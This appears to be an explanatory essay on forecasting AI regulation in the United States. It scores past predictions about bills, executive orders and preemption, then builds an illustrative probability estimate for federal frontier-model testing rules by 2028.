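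Final probabilities are no use for a test like this because they can reflect outcomes that are already known. The original question, Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), closed at 1 per cent after Newsom had vetoed the bill. Struct, which tracks Polymarket's real-money trades, lists 519 traders and $554,000 of trading on the bill, but the latest trades are all at about 99.9 per cent for the side that had won. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) now displays a 3 per cent chance of a moratorium on state AI laws, but does not show what forecasters thought before the 99–1 vote.

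Some people bet correctly against that moratorium for the wrong reason. In Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one trader argued that Senate rules would keep the provision out of a budget bill. Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition for receiving broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian eventually allowed it, but senators voted it down.

Traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* still put the chance at 38 per cent in November 2025 and 24 per cent the following March. Congress had not passed preemption by early December 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* had instead based its forecast on who could block a bill. It argued that Republicans would need about seven Democratic senators to end a filibuster, and so would have to offer a substantial federal policy in return.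 Its forecast that the most likely result was no deal has been the better one so far.

### Forecasts that missed the legal form

In May 2026, an automated trading program raised its estimate of the chance of a new federal AI safety requirement that year from 12 to 45 per cent, after officials said they were studying a vetting system for new models. It posted its explanation on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, where the market probability was 26 per cent later that month. The question covered executive orders as well as laws, but only if they imposed a requirement on AI companies.

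The program correctly predicted an order, but the one Trump signed in June was voluntary, so it did not meet the question's criteria. In July the probability on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which uses the same criteria, was 21 per cent. The page listed the "watered down" order as a reason for the low figure.

Forecasts can also be hard to score when they combine two events. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews its own prediction that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Within two months, Trump signed an order that told the justice department to challenge those laws in court but did not ban them. The Supreme Court has not ruled. If the two events were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the whole prediction had a 25 per cent chance, so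 it could fail even if the part about the order was right.

### Whether regulation would come by default

In November 2023, just after Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI safety summit, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about AI had been too pessimistic about governments. Many of their scenarios assumed that society would hardly react to the danger. Barnett thought it far more likely that governments would adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems spread, and tighten them as the systems improved. He reasoned that AI would improve visibly over years, that governments often listen to experts, and that nearly everyone has a reason to want to survive.

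Unlike most such essays, Barnett's also gave a probability. He put a 60 to 90 per cent chance on the United States adopting, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. If it does, the squared error of his forecast will be between 0.16 (using 60 per cent) and 0.01 (using 90 per cent). If it doesn't, the error will be between 0.36 and 0.81. Traders on a similar question, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, were at 82 per cent in February 2026.

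Some readers objected that the new policies had not come about by default, because AI safety advocates had worked hard for them, and that relaxing would be a mistake. Others replied that China and the European Union had begun to regulate AI before worries about extinction had much influence. Barnett's number can't settle this disagreement because it is a forecast of what will happen with the advocates still at work.

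Other readers doubted that talk would lead to action. One wanted to know how often "political gesturing" about a danger is followed by serious policy, and feared that governments would delay, weaken or divert the rules and then move on to the next crisis. Another expected the industry to capture its regulators, as oil and tobacco companies had done.

Three years later, Barnett looks right about the direction of policy. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed binding rules for frontier developers, and Congress is considering several bills. But the sceptics were right about much else. Trump revoked Biden's order, Barnett's leading example of progress, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Newsom and Hochul accepted only weakened versions of the bills their legislatures had first passed, and the federal government still has no general requirement to test frontier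 models.

Barnett's argument did not depend on which party held power. That omission made the forecast less accurate in 2025, when the incoming president removed the federal rules. It mattered less in 2026, when the same president began to increase control after Mythos.

### Three cases for Trump

Before the 2024 election, three writers from circles that pride themselves on careful reasoning argued for voting for Trump. In spring 2025, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump* compared their predictions with what had happened.

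Hammond's case focused on AI more than the others did. He argued that the next president might be in office when someone built AI as capable as people, and that Republicans would handle this better than Democrats because Democrats had more interest groups to satisfy. He had worked on AI policy for Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and reported that the people preparing for Trump's return took the risks seriously. He also suggested that AI safety did not divide the parties, and linked to a poll in which 64 per cent of Republicans supported Biden's order.

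After three months, the forecast looked wrong. Trump had repealed the order despite the poll, celebrated the launch of a huge data-centre project at a White House event, and told officials to remove ideological bias from AI. Hammond himself said it was too soon to judge. By late 2026 the claim about Trump's team looked better, because the administration had begun to review models for dangerous hacking skills and had got six companies to accept outside audits. But the claim fits badly with a president who called the danger a hoax. Hammond's expectation that the administration would concentrate on China has held up throughout.

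The AI researcher Richard Ngo hoped that technology leaders such as Elon Musk would bring new energy to government, and speculated that Silicon Valley would become the core of the Republican Party within five to ten years. That period has not ended, and the evidence on AI so far is mixed. David Sacks could delay an order with one phone call, but the administration then forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

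Richard Hanania, a political commentator, relied most on party. He expected Republicans to be better for markets and thought Trump's new tariffs would resemble the fairly modest ones of his first term. On election day, traders on one market put the chance that the average tariff would reach 6 per cent in 2025 at 35 per cent, while traders on another put it at 60 per cent. By April 2025, after far larger tariff increases, Hanania was calling the vote for Trump a mistake.

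The review concludes that a general error was underrating Trump as an individual and relying too much on his party's history. The tariffs are good evidence for this, because Trump had promised a universal tariff and readers had pointed that out at the time. The evidence from AI policy is weaker. Trump's first-year policy was close to what his party's platform implied, and in 2026 news about a particular model seems to have mattered at least as much as his personality. All three writers were also trying to persuade people how to vote, so their predictions may have been more optimistic than a neutral forecaster's.

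### A party rule on eight decisions

One simple rule is that left-leaning governments add restrictions and right-leaning ones do not. The table applies this rule to eight decisions. The "any measure" column counts both voluntary and binding measures as restrictions, and the last column counts only binding ones.

| Decision | Who decided | Any measure | Binding measures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order | Right | Hit | Hit |
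| 99–1 vote against the moratorium | Right | Hit | Hit |
| SB 1047 veto | Left | Miss | Miss |
| SB 53 | Left | Hit | Hit |
| RAISE Act | Left | Hit | Hit |
| SB 315 | Left | Hit | Hit |
| Executive Order 14409 | Right | Miss | Hit |
| Labour's promised AI bill | Left | Miss | Miss |
| **Total** | | **5 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 accounts for the whole difference.

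The 99–1 vote counts as a hit only because the Republican-led Senate added no restriction. The Senate also protected the states' power to restrict AI, which people who use the rule would hardly expect. If we count that vote as a miss, the totals fall to four and five.

The rule was right about binding measures in six of the eight decisions, one more than if it had always predicted "no binding measure". Treated as a set of certain forecasts, it has a Brier score of 0.38 for any measure and 0.25 for binding ones, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew only how many of the eight decisions produced each kind of measure would have scored 0.25 and 0.23. Less certain forecasts do better. Giving the left a 75 per cent chance of adding a binding measure and the right a 25 per cent chance scores 0.19, which beats the base rate's 0.23.

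These eight cases illustrate how to score the rule but do not prove how reliable it is. They are prominent decisions chosen after their outcomes were known, and a different selection would change the result. For example, adding Sunak's AI Safety Institute and the export controls on Anthropic would make the totals five of ten and seven of ten. The decisions are also not independent, because New York amended its bill to resemble California's. Even if party made no difference, all three binding measures would come from the left by chance 18 per cent of the time.

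### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know whether, by 31 December 2028, a federal law or final agency rule will require developers to have frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. Voluntary schemes and orders to a single company don't count.

Congress has many proposals for regulating AI. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework with a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration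 by early December, all of which would set up testing and let the government block dangerous models. Only one, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. They show how to build a forecast, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

Most AI bills fail. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* reports that states had enacted 90 of the 694 AI bills it was tracking in 2024, or 13 per cent. The rate in Congress is lower. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted AI law by January 2026, and that law was about intimate images. Several bills could each produce a testing rule, so such a rule is more likely than the passage of any single bill. But Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that even California's fairly light law came almost three years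 after ChatGPT. A base rate of 10 per cent for the two years seems reasonable.

Democrats will control both chambers from January and want testing rules, so the forecaster multiplies the odds by 3. Odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance.

The veto-player step adjusts only for the extra difficulty of getting a Republican president to sign a bill from a Democratic Congress. The base rate already reflects ordinary obstacles such as the filibuster, so counting them again would make the forecast too low. Multiplying the odds by 0.4 lowers the chance to 12 per cent.

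Trump may be more willing to sign than a typical Republican, because he has accepted outside audits in a voluntary accord and imposed a binding restriction on one developer. But he still says he opposes robust regulation, so the forecaster multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 17 per cent.

**An incident.** A disaster far worse than anything in 2026 could change many votes at once. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of one in time to affect the law, and that it would multiply the odds by 5, which would raise the chance of a rule from 17 to 50 per cent. The final forecast is then

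0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 17% ≈ 27%

Considering more ways in which a rule might come about can make a forecast worse. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine many detailed scenarios, the foxes in particular found so many of them plausible that their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
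| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 16% to 42% |
| Party control multiplies the odds by | 2 | 4 | 20% to 32% |
| Veto players multiply the odds by | 0.25 | 0.6 | 19% to 34% |
| The leader multiplies the odds by | 0.3 | 4 | 8% to 46% |
| Chance of a major incident | 10% | 60% | 20% to 37% |

The assumption about Trump matters most, but only because it has the widest range. Doubling any of the three multipliers would change the forecast by the same amount. The range is wide because the evidence about him conflicts. If he is determined to veto any testing requirement, a rule needs either a disaster or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If he would accept a testing requirement in exchange for overriding state laws, the forecast rises to nearly 50 per cent. The base rate matters second most, though forecasters seldom spend as long on it as on Trump.

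The simple party rule gives no clear answer here, because it predicts a restriction if "the government" means Congress and no restriction if it means the president.

Other forecasters disagree widely. On Metaculus, the chance that the federal government would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 was 35 per cent in August 2025 (Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025)) and 25 per cent that November (Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025)). By June 2026 it was back at 35 per cent, with 167 forecasters, according to a Metaculus list of related questions. An executive order would also satisfy the Metaculus question, so a forecast of 27 per cent for a law or agency rule is roughly consistent with it. The Metaculus figures predate the Democrats' victory in the midterms.

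Yet in February 2026 traders on Manifold gave an 82 per cent chance to testing requirements for frontier models by 2028. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but small markets can also be badly wrong. In Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, traders gave a national AI safety law a 69 per cent chance before 2029 and a 66 per cent chance before 2030. These figures are inconsistent, since any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030.

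The wording of the deadline could matter as much as any of the political assumptions. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the question required a rule to be in force by the end of 2028, Congress would have to pass such a bill by mid-2027, and a forecaster might lower the probability from 27 per cent to 10 or 15 per cent. An agency would also need time to propose a rule and consider public comments, as a trader on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* argued when betting against a binding rule in 2026. Extending the deadline by a year would raise the probability. The forecast would then depend partly on the 2028 election, because a new president takes office on 20 January 2029, and the winner's party could become one of the most useful inputs.
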